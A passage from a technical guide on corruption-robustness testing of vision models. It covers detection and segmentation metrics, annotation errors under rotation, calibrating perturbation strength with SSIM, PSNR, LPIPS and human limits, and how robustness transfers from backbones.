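The mean is average perturbed performance, computed with average precision instead of accuracy. It can be fairly high even for a detector that finds nothing in snow, because snow is only one of 15 perturbations.

The ratio can mislead in a different way, by rising when performance on damaged images falls. Michaelis and colleagues trained the same detector on ordinary COCO photographs and on copies that software had repainted in the textures of random paintings. Training on the repainted copies lowered performance on damaged images from 18.2 to 14.1. rPC still rose from 50.2% to 65.6%, but only because performance on clean images fell further, from 36.3 to 21.5. The group ranks models by mPC and asks for all three numbers, which seems the right policy.

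Ratios from different datasets are also hard to compare. The same detector, trained on ordinary images from each dataset, kept 60.4% of its performance on PASCAL VOC but 33.4% on Cityscapes. Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in Cityscapes, which is a plausible explanation, but part of the gap may come from the measure. The PASCAL VOC figure uses the lenient threshold of 0.5, while the Cityscapes figure averages over thresholds up to 0.95. Average precision also tends to fall as a test set grows, so the group used 725 images of each condition when they compared clear, rainy and snowy driving scenes.

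A tester who worries about the worst condition can take the minimum instead of the mean. The generalization ability measure (GAM) does this in Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues' *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), a study of segmentation models:

$$GAM_s = \min_{c}\ mIoU_{c,s}$$

GAM is computed at severity level 3 because level 1 is considered too weak and level 5 too strong. It is the minimum score across the 15 perturbations, so it doesn't measure performance on the other 14. If one model scores 40 on fourteen perturbations and 10 on the last, and another scores 12 on all fifteen, GAM ranks the second model higher, although its mean is 12 and the first model's is 38.

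Across their segmentation models, Agnihotri and colleagues found that GAM and the mean agreed so closely that they consider the two interchangeable. This did not carry over well to detection. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark, uses the worst mAP instead of the worst mIoU and adds eight perturbations from a second set, some of which take account of scene depth. Every detector had a very low GAM because two kinds of motion blur and a fog made the detectors fail almost completely, though most perturbations left reasonable scores. The tests were kept because they are realistic, which is a good reason, but a minimum that is very low for every model gives a buyer little help in choosing one.

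GAM is also a weaker worst-case measure than the robustness score. It picks out the worst kind of perturbation but averages over the whole dataset within that kind, so a tester can't use it to count the individual pedestrians the model loses.

### Moving the annotation with the image

These scores mean little if the annotation is wrong. Noise and blur leave every object where it was, so the old annotation still fits. After a rotation, a shift or a change of scale, the annotation has to be updated to match. Masks are easy to update because the software can apply the same transformation to the mask as to the image. Boxes can be updated exactly after shifts, flips, changes of scale and quarter turns. After a rotation by any other angle, the new box depends on the shape of the object inside, which the old box doesn't record.

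*Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection* (Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues, 2021) found that widely used software handled image rotation by rotating the old box and drawing a new upright box around it. The new box always contains the object, but it is usually too big.

Take an elliptical object that fills a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and rotate the image by 15 degrees. The upright box around the rotated old box measures

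$$100\cos 15^\circ + 50\sin 15^\circ \approx 109.5 \quad\text{by}\quad 100\sin 15^\circ + 50\cos 15^\circ \approx 74.2$$

The tight box around the rotated ellipse measures

$$2\sqrt{50^2\cos^2 15^\circ + 25^2\sin^2 15^\circ} \approx 97.5 \quad\text{by}\quad 2\sqrt{50^2\sin^2 15^\circ + 25^2\cos^2 15^\circ} \approx 54.8$$

A perfect detector returns the tight box, which lies entirely inside the oversized one. Their overlap is therefore the ratio of their areas, about 5,340 / 8,125, or 0.66. The detector passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.75. It passes four of COCO's ten thresholds, so on a test set made up of such objects its average precision would be 40 out of 100.

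Leaving the old box in place can be better or much worse, depending on where the object is. Software normally rotates an image about its centre, so objects near the edge travel a long way:

| Annotation after a 15-degree rotation | Size | Overlap with a perfect detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tight box, redrawn from the object's shape | 97.5 × 54.8 | 1.00 |
| Box around the rotated old box | 109.5 × 74.2 | 0.66 |
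| Old box, object at the centre of the image | 100 × 50 | 0.89 |
| Old box, object 300 pixels to the right of the centre | 100 × 50 | 0.00 |

For their own rotation tests on COCO, Kalra and colleagues rotated the segmentation masks and drew new boxes around them, which is the best method when masks are available. Where they aren't, Kalra and colleagues suggest treating every object as the largest ellipse that fits its box. This is exact in the example and closer than the oversized box on average. But when they tried it on randomly generated shapes, the expected overlap with the true box was only about 0.73. That may be good enough for training a detector, but it is too loose for a test with a threshold of 0.75. A tester without masks could draw new boxes by hand on a sample of rotated images, or use only very small angles.

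The elastic test in ImageNet-C has the same problem, though less obviously. It stretches and shifts parts of the picture, which hardly matters for a label but moves the edges of objects. Becker and colleagues warn in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that the annotations in their COCO tests do not move with the image, so the drop in performance reflects both real detector failures and annotation errors. They took the elastic function from the line of detection benchmarks that Michaelis and colleagues started.

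The same shift reduces overlap more for small objects. If the warp moves an object five pixels sideways, a perfect detection of a car 200 pixels wide still has an overlap of 0.95 with the old box. For a pedestrian 20 pixels wide, the overlap is 0.60.

The annotation error may be largest at the severity levels that a tester would assume are the mildest. Becker and colleagues measured how strongly each level alters COCO images, and levels 1 and 2 of the elastic test changed them more than levels 3 to 5 on all three measures. They add that a lower level can shift the content further than a higher one.

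The elastic test makes up one fifteenth of mPC, so the damage there is limited, but it could determine the entire GAM score if its result is the minimum. A tester can repair the test by applying the same warp to the masks and redrawing the boxes, or report it separately and leave it out of both scores.

### Rebuilding the worst-case score

With correct annotations and a tolerance, the robustness score works for any output. Let $q_i(\tau)$ be the quality of the output for object $i$ after change $\tau$, measured against the moved annotation. For a box, $q$ is the overlap. Let $D_t$ be the objects for which the output reaches the tolerance $t$ without any disturbance. Then

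$$R_t = \frac{\text{number of objects in } D_t \text{ with } q_i(\tau) \geq t \text{ for every change } \tau \text{ in the test}}{\text{number of objects in } D_t}$$

The tester also has to choose a confidence threshold for counting a box, ideally the one the finished system will use. Average precision doesn't need this choice because it is calculated across all confidence thresholds.

In an invented example, a detector looks at three objects under three strengths of blur, with these overlaps:

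| Object | No blur | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Cyclist | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Pedestrian | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

At a tolerance of 0.5, the car and the cyclist survive every blur strength, so the score is two out of three, or 67%. At 0.7, only the car survives, and the score is 33%. At 0.75, the score rises to 50% because the pedestrian's box misses the tolerance even without blur and is no longer counted. A stricter tolerance can therefore raise the score even though the detector hasn't improved, so a tester should always report the number of objects in $D_t$ next to the score.

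Annotation errors affect this score more than they would an average, because one bad angle is enough to fail an object. For the ellipse with the oversized box, the overlap of a perfect detection drops below 0.75 at about 9 degrees. In a rotation test up to 15 degrees, a perfect detector would therefore score 100% on such objects at a tolerance of 0.5 and 0% at 0.75.

The per-object score ignores false alarms, so a detector that covered the image with boxes would score very well. If false alarms matter, the tester can score whole images and count an image as correct only if the detector finds every object and adds nothing. This score is much harsher. If the detector has an independent 95% chance of still finding each of ten objects, it has only about a 60% chance of finding all ten.

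The choice of tolerance can change the outcome of a comparison. Kalra and colleagues trained two detectors for picking transparent objects out of bins, one without rotated images and one with rotated images and oversized boxes. On ordinary upright test images, their average precision was nearly identical at a threshold of 0.5 (79.14 and 79.09), but at 0.75 the first scored 54.3 and the second 28.45. The stricter threshold is the relevant one for a robot arm that has to grip a glass by its edge.

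A similar reversal occurs with optical flow, the task of estimating how far each pixel moves between two video frames. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) tested nine flow models on 20 perturbations. GMFlow ranked second most robust by average change in output, at 2.98 pixels, and FlowNet2 ranked eighth, at 7.01. FlowNet2 ranked second by the share of pixels whose output changed by more than one pixel, at 18.84%, and GMFlow ranked last, at 40.89%. The rankings differ because GMFlow's output changes slightly at many pixels, while FlowNet2's changes at fewer pixels but sometimes by a very large amount. Rain and snow alone account for nearly three quarters of FlowNet2's average change.

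Oei and colleagues compare each output with the model's own output on the clean frames rather than with the true motion. They argue that a comparison with the truth mixes robustness with accuracy. Their method also needs no annotations, so a tester can use it on unlabelled recordings from a new site. But an output can be stable and still wrong. Defocus blur changed the output of SPyNet, an older model, by only 0.57 pixels on average, about the same as FlowFormer's 0.55. Before any blur, SPyNet was off by 4.16 pixels and FlowFormer by 0.72. Where annotations exist, the rebuilt score is the safer choice.

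The tolerance should come from the use, and the tester should set it before seeing any results. These are possible starting points, with an example of what each would let through:

| Output | Counts as correct if | Would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Box | right class, overlap of at least 0.5 | a box that cuts off a third of a pedestrian |
| Mask | overlap of at least 0.7 for each object | a missing hand |
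| Depth map | at least 95% of pixels within 25% of the true distance | a distant pedestrian in the other 5% |
| Identity match | similarity above the threshold for the same person, below it for different people | a match that only just clears the threshold |

Identity matching needs two scores, one for pairs of photographs of the same person and one for pairs of different people. Heavy blur can make the model rate all faces as similar. The same-person pairs would then stay above the match threshold and score close to 100%, while the system wrongly accepted pairs of different people as matches.

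## Setting the strength of each test for the new data

A 15-degree rotation is the same on any image, but most other perturbations have settings in pixels or grey levels, so their effect depends on the images. Copying "blur, level 3" to a new dataset may produce a test that is far harder or easier than the original.

### Image size, object size and bit depth

The two traffic sign models show why image size matters, because one takes images 32 pixels wide and the other images 299 pixels wide. Suppose a sign has soft stripes that repeat eight times across the image. Each repeat is 4 pixels wide in the small image and about 37 pixels wide in the large one. A Gaussian blur of radius $\sigma$ (strictly, its standard deviation in pixels) leaves stripes of width $p$ with this share of their contrast:

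$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2}$$

With a radius of 2 pixels, the stripes keep 0.7% of their contrast in the small image and about 95% in the large one. The large image would need a radius of about 19 pixels to lose as much contrast as the small one.

Resizing also changes the strength of a test. If software shrinks a noisy 299-pixel image to 32 pixels, each new pixel averages about 87 old ones, and the noise drops to roughly a ninth. The smallest signs in the German benchmark are about 25 pixels wide, so the larger model receives them at twelve times their original width. A 2-pixel blur applied after this enlargement has only the effect of a 0.17-pixel blur on the original photograph. Camera blur and sensor noise therefore belong before any resizing, with settings in pixels of the original image.

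Scaling the blur with the image works only if the objects scale too. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested detectors that look for missing people in drone images. Their strongest motion blur was 2.5% of the frame width in both datasets, which came to 100 pixels on frames 4,000 pixels wide and 16 pixels on frames 640 pixels wide. But most people in both datasets had bounding boxes roughly 32 to 96 pixels on a side. The 100-pixel blur smeared people over more than their own width, and none of the three detectors found more than 0.3% of them, compared with 33% to 48% under the 16-pixel blur.

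*CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, scales blur to the objects instead. It measures the typical distance between neighbouring heads in each image and sets medium motion blur to 15% of that distance. The blur is 2.6 pixels in a dataset with heads 17 pixels apart and 5.0 pixels in one with heads 33 pixels apart. This makes datasets more comparable, but a real camera doesn't shake less when the crowd is denser. The test therefore measures how much blur a model can take relative to the spacing between heads, and the tester still has to find out how much blur the camera produces.

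The effect of a given noise or brightness setting depends on the image's bit depth. An ordinary photograph stores each colour value in 8 bits, from 0 to 255. X-ray and thermal cameras often use 12 bits or more, which gives at least 4,096 levels. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels covers about 4% of the range in an 8-bit image but 0.2% in a 12-bit image. Software written for 8-bit images may also reduce every value above 255 to 255, which would destroy most of a 12-bit image.

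### Measuring how much an image has changed

Instead of trusting the level number, a tester can compare each damaged image with its original. Three measures are common:

- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the average squared difference between pixels, $MSE$, and the largest possible pixel value, $L$: $PSNR = 10\log_{10}(L^2/MSE)$. The unit is the decibel (dB). A higher value means a smaller change, and a drop of 6 dB means about four times the squared difference.
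- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and averages the results. Identical images score 1.
- Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images through a trained neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal responses are. Identical images score 0, and a higher value means a larger change.

Becker and colleagues calculated all three for 19 perturbations in the ImageNet-C style on COCO photographs, in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. They report SSIM as 1 − SSIM, so that a higher number means stronger damage. These are some of their averages:

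| Test and level | 1 − SSIM | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 1 | 0.010 | 22.3 | 0.329 |
| Gaussian noise, 5 | 0.067 | 10.6 | 0.664 |
| Fog, 1 | 0.163 | 13.9 | 0.206 |
| Fog, 5 | 0.207 | 11.8 | 0.404 |
| JPEG compression, 5 | 0.021 | 24.4 | 0.416 |
| Elastic, 1 | 0.099 | 14.4 | 0.424 |
| Elastic, 2 | 0.137 | 12.8 | 0.511 |
| Elastic, 3 | 0.036 | 18.7 | 0.207 |
| Elastic, 4 | 0.038 | 18.6 | 0.332 |
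| Elastic, 5 | 0.042 | 18.2 | 0.404 |

The heaviest noise changes a photograph less than the lightest fog when measured by SSIM (0.067 against 0.163), but more than three times as much when measured by LPIPS (0.664 against 0.206). The noise is also stronger than the fog by PSNR.

In the elastic rows, strength drops after level 2, with LPIPS falling from 0.511 to 0.207. A tester who plots a detector's performance against the level number might see it recover at level 3 and look for the cause in the detector. The saturation test has a similar dip, with an LPIPS of 0.187 at level 2 and 0.083 at level 3.

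Measuring also exposes differences between software packages. Becker and colleagues measured the 24-test set from image-quality research. Its Gaussian blur leaves the image unchanged at level 1, while the ImageNet-C version already has an LPIPS of 0.171 at that level. Five of the set's tests, including impulse noise and colour shift, stayed at 50 dB at every level, which in this table means no measurable change. The software may have needed its images in another format. Any model would pass those five tests, and without the measurements a tester could easily report the result as perfect robustness.

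### Can the SSIM figures be right?

The changes in SSIM in the table are surprisingly small for such heavy noise. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, which took its noise and fog images from the published ImageNet-C files, reports the opposite order for noise and fog. It measured an SSIM of 0.17 for noise at level 5 and 0.64 for fog at level 1, so 1 − SSIM is 0.83 and 0.36 respectively. The noise on COCO was slightly stronger by PSNR (10.6 dB against 13.4 dB), yet it changed SSIM by only a twelfth as much.

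Becker and colleagues' own results contain a similar mismatch. At level 5, the Gaussian blurs from the two packages have similar PSNR (20.8 and 21.3 dB) and LPIPS (0.544 and 0.491), but 1 − SSIM is 0.032 for one and 0.393 for the other. Two similar blurs should not differ that much, so the SSIM calculation most likely differed between the two sets of results.

That is easy to do by accident. For two windows with means $\mu_x, \mu_y$, variances $\sigma_x^2, \sigma_y^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$,

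$$SSIM = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}, \qquad C_1 = (0.01L)^2,\quad C_2 = (0.03L)^2$$

*DSSIM* (2022), a paper on comparing scientific data, points out that $L$ has to match the pixel range, which is 255 for 8-bit images and 1 for images stored as fractions between 0 and 1. If a window of fractions has a variance of 0.01, adding independent noise with the same variance gives an SSIM of 0.68 with $L = 1$. If the tester leaves $L$ at 255, the constant $C_2$ is far larger than the variances and SSIM is 0.9998. Even correct programs can disagree. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) compares ten public implementations, which differ in window shape, scaling and treatment of the image border.

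### Copying the levels

Strength levels copied from the original battery need no tuning and keep the results comparable with published ones, so they are worth running once on a new dataset of similar images. If the images differ much in size or content, the copied levels no longer set the right strength for each test.

The same severity level can mean different noise strengths in different published versions of one benchmark. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* reports a measured PSNR of 13.4 dB for level 5 Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C and 20.3 dB in the CIFAR-10 version, whose images are 32 pixels wide. The strongest Gaussian noise in the CIFAR-10 version is therefore only about as strong as level 2 or 3 in ImageNet-C. A model that loses 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 30 on ImageNet at level 5 is not necessarily less robust on ImageNet.

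### Making all tests equally strong by SSIM

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, a benchmark for medical image models, replace copied settings with five bands of SSIM:

| Level | SSIM between original and damaged image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90–0.98 |
| 2 | 0.80–0.89 |
| 3 | 0.70–0.79 |
| 4 | 0.60–0.69 |
| 5 | 0.50–0.59 |

Software finds the setting for each perturbation by binary search. It tries the middle of the allowed range and measures SSIM. If the image is too similar to the original, it searches the stronger half of the range next, and if the image is too different, it searches the weaker half. It repeats this until SSIM falls within the band. This requires no volunteers or field measurements, and the settings adapt to the size and texture of the new images. The search relies on SSIM falling steadily as the setting rises.

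Some perturbations never reach the lowest band, so Cui and colleagues limit the number of search steps. If the search ends without reaching that band, a tester should leave level 5 empty for that test instead of giving the label to the closest setting.

The larger problem is that equal SSIM doesn't mean equal damage. If the COCO figures are right, noise at level 5 has an SSIM of 0.93, which falls in the mildest band, although it is the strongest damage in the table by LPIPS. If the ImageNet figures are right, noise at level 1 has an SSIM of 0.58 and belongs in the hardest band. Either SSIM is a poor guide to the strength of noise or its value depends heavily on the program that computes it, so it shouldn't be used alone for calibration. A tester who uses the bands should name the program and its settings, and check the result with LPIPS and by eye.

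SSIM is also an average over the whole picture. A plain square that hides a distant pedestrian may cover 1% of the image and leave SSIM near 0.99, and the binary search would then keep enlarging the square. SSIM can also overstate the effect of movement because it compares windows at the same position. Shifting a finely textured image by a few pixels can lower SSIM sharply even though the image is no harder to interpret. Cui and colleagues include rotation, scaling and translation among their basic perturbations, and a range in degrees or percent makes more sense for these.

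Adding a second measure helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* tuned its six sensor and transmission tests with both PSNR and SSIM. At level 5, placing a large patch over the image and scattering black and white pixels across it gave nearly the same PSNR (11.8 and 11.4 dB) but very different SSIM (0.67 and 0.14). The paper warns that levels are comparable only within one type of damage.

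### Stopping where people start to fail

Another option is to set the upper end of each range at the point where human performance drops, as Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) do in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They measure damage with visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the original's visual information survives. Their "visual change" is 1 − VIF, which runs from 0 for no visible loss to 1 for complete loss.

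For each of eight perturbations, they made 1,000 altered photographs from ImageNet. Participants saw a photograph for a fifth of a second and decided whether it showed a car, and five people judged each one. Hu and colleagues then sorted the answers by visual change and looked for the point at which accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. They repeated this for four perturbations on CIFAR-10:

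| Perturbation | Limit on ImageNet | Limit on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

People tolerate less damage on the small, already blurry CIFAR-10 images, so these limits carry over to a new kind of image no better than copied levels do. They hold for new images of the same kind, since the curves did not differ significantly when Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with random subsets of 60% of the images.

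The limits also show that copied ranges are arbitrary. On ImageNet-C, the brightness test goes beyond what people tolerate, while the Gaussian noise, defocus and frost tests stop short of it. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 14 perturbations and 7,718 participants. Nine of the perturbations were also in ImageNet-C, whose five levels covered only 33% to 59% of the full range of visual change for them. Almost all of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise images lay in the upper half of the range, and the ranking of some models changed once the test included weaker noise.

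A human limit is easy to defend because it doesn't require the model to read images that people can't. It suits tasks that people do today, such as driving. But the limit is probably lower for reading a speed sign than for making a yes-or-no decision about a car, which is easier. The tester would need radiologists to set the limit for chest X-rays, and it isn't obvious whose vision should set it for a thermal camera. VIF also can't handle rotation or stretching, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge.

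The point where people fail may no longer be the right upper limit for a test's strength either, because the best models could all pass. Shen and colleagues found three models that were more accurate than people under extreme Gaussian noise, although people did better over the whole range of noise levels. In 2025, Li and colleagues compared models with 19 participants on the six highly unusual perturbations in LAION-C, and the best models matched or beat the best participants.

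### Using units from the field

None of these methods shows whether the damage will happen. To find that out, the tester needs physical units, such as exposure time, light level or radiation dose, and measurements from the place of use.

Suppose the vegetable grader's belt moves at no more than 0.5 metres per second and its camera's exposure lasts 2 milliseconds. A carrot then moves at most 1 millimetre during the exposure. If each pixel covers half a millimetre, the motion blur is at most 2 pixels long, so a test range of 0 to 3 pixels includes some margin. For X-rays, the random noise relative to the signal is inversely proportional to the square root of the dose, so a quarter of the normal dose doubles it. The hospital's lowest permitted dose therefore sets the upper end of the noise test.

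Vinaykumar and Kamasani describe their low-light test in photographic stops, where each stop halves the light. Its three levels are losses of 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops, so the darkest images keep about 4.5% of the light. They chose the levels to run from mild to severe and did not fit them to real missions, so a rescue team still needs to take a light meter reading to find where its own conditions fall on this scale.

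Equal physical strength doesn't mean equal difficulty either. At the highest level, Vinaykumar and Kamasani's simulated smoke lets through about 25% of the light and their simulated dust about 24%, and the two leave almost the same contrast. On the lower-altitude dataset, the detector YOLOv11 still found 39% of the people in smoke but only 6% in dust. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not isolate the cause, which could be the dust's colour or grain. If both conditions occur at that strength, the difference is a finding about the detector, not a reason to adjust the dust test.

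Some conditions, like rain and snow, have no convenient unit of strength. For these, Hasan and Peng measured properties such as contrast, brightness and colour saturation in photographs of real bad weather, and kept the simulated weather between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those values. This rules out absurd settings, but it also excludes the most extreme tenth of real values at each end, where a robustness test may matter most.

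Field measurements are the best basis for the upper end of a range, because a test failure then corresponds to conditions that can occur. They also take the most work, and measurements from a mild winter at one site may miss conditions that matter at another. Hasan and Peng combine several methods: camera settings where those exist, head spacing for blur, real photographs for weather, and a visual check that the annotated people are still visible. Most testers will probably need a similar mixture.

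### Recognising a bad range

| What the tester sees | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Every model scores about as well as on clean images | range too weak, or software that does nothing | PSNR and LPIPS at each level |
| Every model scores near zero | range too strong, or a weakness they share | whether people can still do the task |
| Scores recover at a higher level | levels out of order | measured strength of each level |
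| Scores collapse on one dataset only | setting does not fit the objects | blur length divided by object width |

A range of test strengths that is too weak hides differences between models. Li and colleagues tuned LAION-C so that accuracy was nearly perfect at the easiest level, and either people or a standard model scored at chance at the hardest. Across nine models, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other common benchmarks. This wider spread helps rank models, but it doesn't make the levels realistic.

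At the other extreme, the damage can hide the object completely. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the internal representations of image models, leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because this often happens at that level.

A detector can score zero on images that still contain usable information. In the darkest drone images, all three detectors found nobody on either dataset. After Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained them on the lower-altitude dataset with the two milder levels of darkness, the detectors found 6% to 19% of the people at the darkest level. The mildest level was more useful for choosing a detector. At that level, on the high-altitude images, Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people, YOLOv11 found 5% and RT-DETR found none.

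The upper end of the strength range needs the most care when the tester uses the robustness score, which requires a correct answer at every strength. If the strongest setting makes the task impossible, every model scores zero, regardless of its results at the other settings. In an average over five equally weighted levels, the same mistake lowers a model's score by at most a fifth of the maximum.

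## What happened when basic tests were used for detection, segmentation and depth

A test carries over to a new task if, for example, a blur written for photographs of single objects also gives useful scores on street scenes. Its results might carry over too, meaning that a classifier's score on blurred photographs would predict how well a detector built from the same network handles blurred street scenes. A tester could then skip many of the new runs, but Berghoff and colleagues conjectured only that the tests would transfer.

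### The ImageNet-C tests on object detectors

Michaelis and colleagues reused the tests for detection in 2019, two years before the conjecture, and called the damaged datasets PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. They kept the perturbations the same but had to fix the software. The original code worked only at fixed image sizes, often required square images and could not process greyscale ones, which make up 2–3% of PASCAL VOC and COCO. The frost test pastes in photographs of frost, which could be too small for the new images. Motion blur and snow relied on a separate graphics program. The group released the fixed code as a free package that works on images of any size, so later testers don't have to repeat the work.

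These are some of the average precision scores, with the damaged score averaged over all perturbations and levels:

| Detector | Backbone | Dataset | Undamaged | Damaged | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | COCO | 35.6 | 17.8 | 50.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | COCO | 40.4 | 20.1 | 49.7% |
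| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | COCO | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101 | COCO | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

As tests, the perturbations worked. They lowered every detector's score a good deal, but left enough of it to compare detectors.

A detector's backbone turns the image into features, and its head turns those features into boxes. Michaelis and colleagues tested five detectors with different heads on the same ResNet-50 backbone, and all five kept between 49.7% and 50.2% of their COCO performance when the images were damaged. Giving Faster R-CNN the larger ResNeXt-101 backbone added 5.0 points on undamaged images and 5.2 on damaged ones. Switching to the Cascade head instead added 4.1 points on undamaged images but only 1.9 on damaged ones. The group concludes that a better head can't recover information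 that the backbone has lost.

The type of output also mattered little. Mask R-CNN produces both boxes and masks from one backbone. On COCO, it kept 50.1% of its performance on boxes and 49.1% on masks.

Developers usually start a detector or segmentation model from a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. If robustness depends mostly on the backbone, there is good reason to hope results carry over between tasks.

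### Recent models

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* extended the tests, at severity level 3, to 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, some as recent as 2024. Newer models scored much better on undamaged images, but robustness improved more slowly.

The backbone mattered here too. Models with transformer backbones, which compare distant parts of an image directly, were more robust than most with convolutional backbones, which build up features from small neighbourhoods. On damaged images, the detectors DINO and DDQ-DETR did relatively well with a large Swin transformer backbone but very poorly with ResNet-50. More parameters helped only moderately.

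In the benchmark, segmentation models that did well on undamaged Cityscapes images also did well on undamaged images from ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes with 150 classes, but their worst scores under any perturbation correlated only weakly between the two datasets. The measure may partly explain this, since a minimum depends on a single test, but a tester who changes the dataset but not the task should still rerun the battery.

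The two motion blurs and the fog that made the detectors fail almost completely all came from the second set of perturbations, which uses scene depth. The simpler ImageNet-C versions did not cause such a failure. Detectors ranked much the same on both sets when results were averaged over each set, so the simpler tests are adequate for comparing detectors, but a car maker who ran only those tests would not discover the near-complete failures.

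This benchmark includes an attack similar to the pixel tests in the traffic sign study. The attack uses the model's own gradients to find the most harmful changes to an image, and it may change each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels. It is easy to run on segmentation models, but at this strength nearly all of them failed completely, so it can't rank them. In earlier results that the benchmark reproduces, one such attack cut PSPNet's overlap score from 76.9 to 0.13 in ten steps. For detectors, performance under attack didn't correlate with performance under ordinary perturbations, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

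### Do hardened classifiers stay robust?

Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested directly whether robustness carries over with the backbone. They compared four backbones:

- "Regular" is an ordinary ResNet-50.
- "ANT" is a ResNet-50 hardened by training on noise.
- "DeepAug+" is a ResNet-50 hardened by training on images distorted in many ways.
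- "Swin-T" is a small Swin transformer of similar size, with no special hardening.

In the first experiment, they froze each backbone at its ImageNet-trained weights and trained only a new head. The table gives the percentage of performance each model lost under the four ImageNet-C groups, with detection measured on COCO and segmentation on ADE20K.

| Task | Backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather |
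|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Regular | 36.1 | 44.0 | 21.2 | 17.6 |
| Detection | ANT | 21.9 | 39.3 | 17.7 | 16.2 |
| Detection | DeepAug+ | 16.4 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 11.3 |
| Detection | Swin-T | 18.0 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 10.1 |
| Segmentation | Regular | 49.0 | 29.4 | 17.0 | 25.7 |
| Segmentation | ANT | 17.8 | 23.4 | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Segmentation | DeepAug+ | 20.1 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 19.1 |
| Segmentation | Swin-T | 13.6 | 23.5 | 16.4 | 14.3 |

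With the regular backbone, blur did the most harm in detection and noise did the most harm in segmentation. With Swin-T, blur was the worst group for both tasks, so the most harmful perturbation depends partly on the backbone. The tasks may also matter, since blur makes edges hard to place and COCO rewards tight boxes, while a segmentation model has to classify every noisy pixel. But the datasets and measures also differ. Even if noise does little harm to a detector, a tester can't safely drop the noise tests from a segmentation battery.

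The ranking of the backbones carried over much better. On ImageNet-C, DeepAug+ was the most robust, followed by Swin-T, ANT and Regular. The order is the same for detection, with average losses over the table's 15 tests of 18.2%, 21.3%, 23.9% and 29.3%. For segmentation, Swin-T loses slightly less (17.2%) than DeepAug+ (17.8%), and ANT and Regular remain third and fourth.

In practice, people rarely freeze the backbone. They usually continue training the whole network on the new task, which is called fine-tuning, because it normally gives better performance. When Yamada and Otani fine-tuned the networks, the two hardened ones still lost less than the regular one in detection and segmentation. But Swin-T did best on both tasks, ahead of DeepAug+, which had been the most robust on ImageNet-C. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the regular network was the most robust of all.

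The CIFAR-10 result is odd because classifying small photographs is closer to the original task than detecting objects is. So similarity between tasks doesn't seem to be what preserves robustness. The change in image size may have mattered, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Yamada and Otani suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite robustness stored in a network's weights, but not robustness that comes from its architecture. That fits their results, though they compared only two architectures.

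They also tried four networks trained to resist adversarial attacks of different strengths. The one trained against the weakest attacks lost the least on ImageNet-C and the most in detection and segmentation. These results don't establish a complete reversal, because the losses are percentages of each model's own score on undamaged images, and the networks trained against stronger attacks had less to lose on the new tasks, where they started from lower scores.

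Michaelis and colleagues had found something similar with repainted photographs. Adding repainted ImageNet pictures to the first stage of training raised the damaged-image score on PASCAL VOC by 4.9 points, from 45.7 to 50.6. Adding repainted pictures to the detector's own training raised it by 7.6 points, from 48.6 to 56.2. On COCO the gains were 0.5 and 2.2 points, respectively. The two experiments used slightly different detectors, but both suggest that only part of the robustness from the first stage reaches the new task.

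Training on damaged pictures at the second stage doesn't always help. Yamada and Otani trained a backbone with PRIME, which applies random distortions to training images, and then fine-tuned it with and without further distortions. On ADE20K, the further distortions raised the damaged-image score from 28.6 to 30.6. On COCO, they lowered it from 28.3 to 24.8 and lowered the undamaged score from 36.4 to 31.5. The percentage of the COCO score lost to damage still improved slightly, from 22.3% to 21.2%, which is another reason not to judge a detector by that percentage alone.

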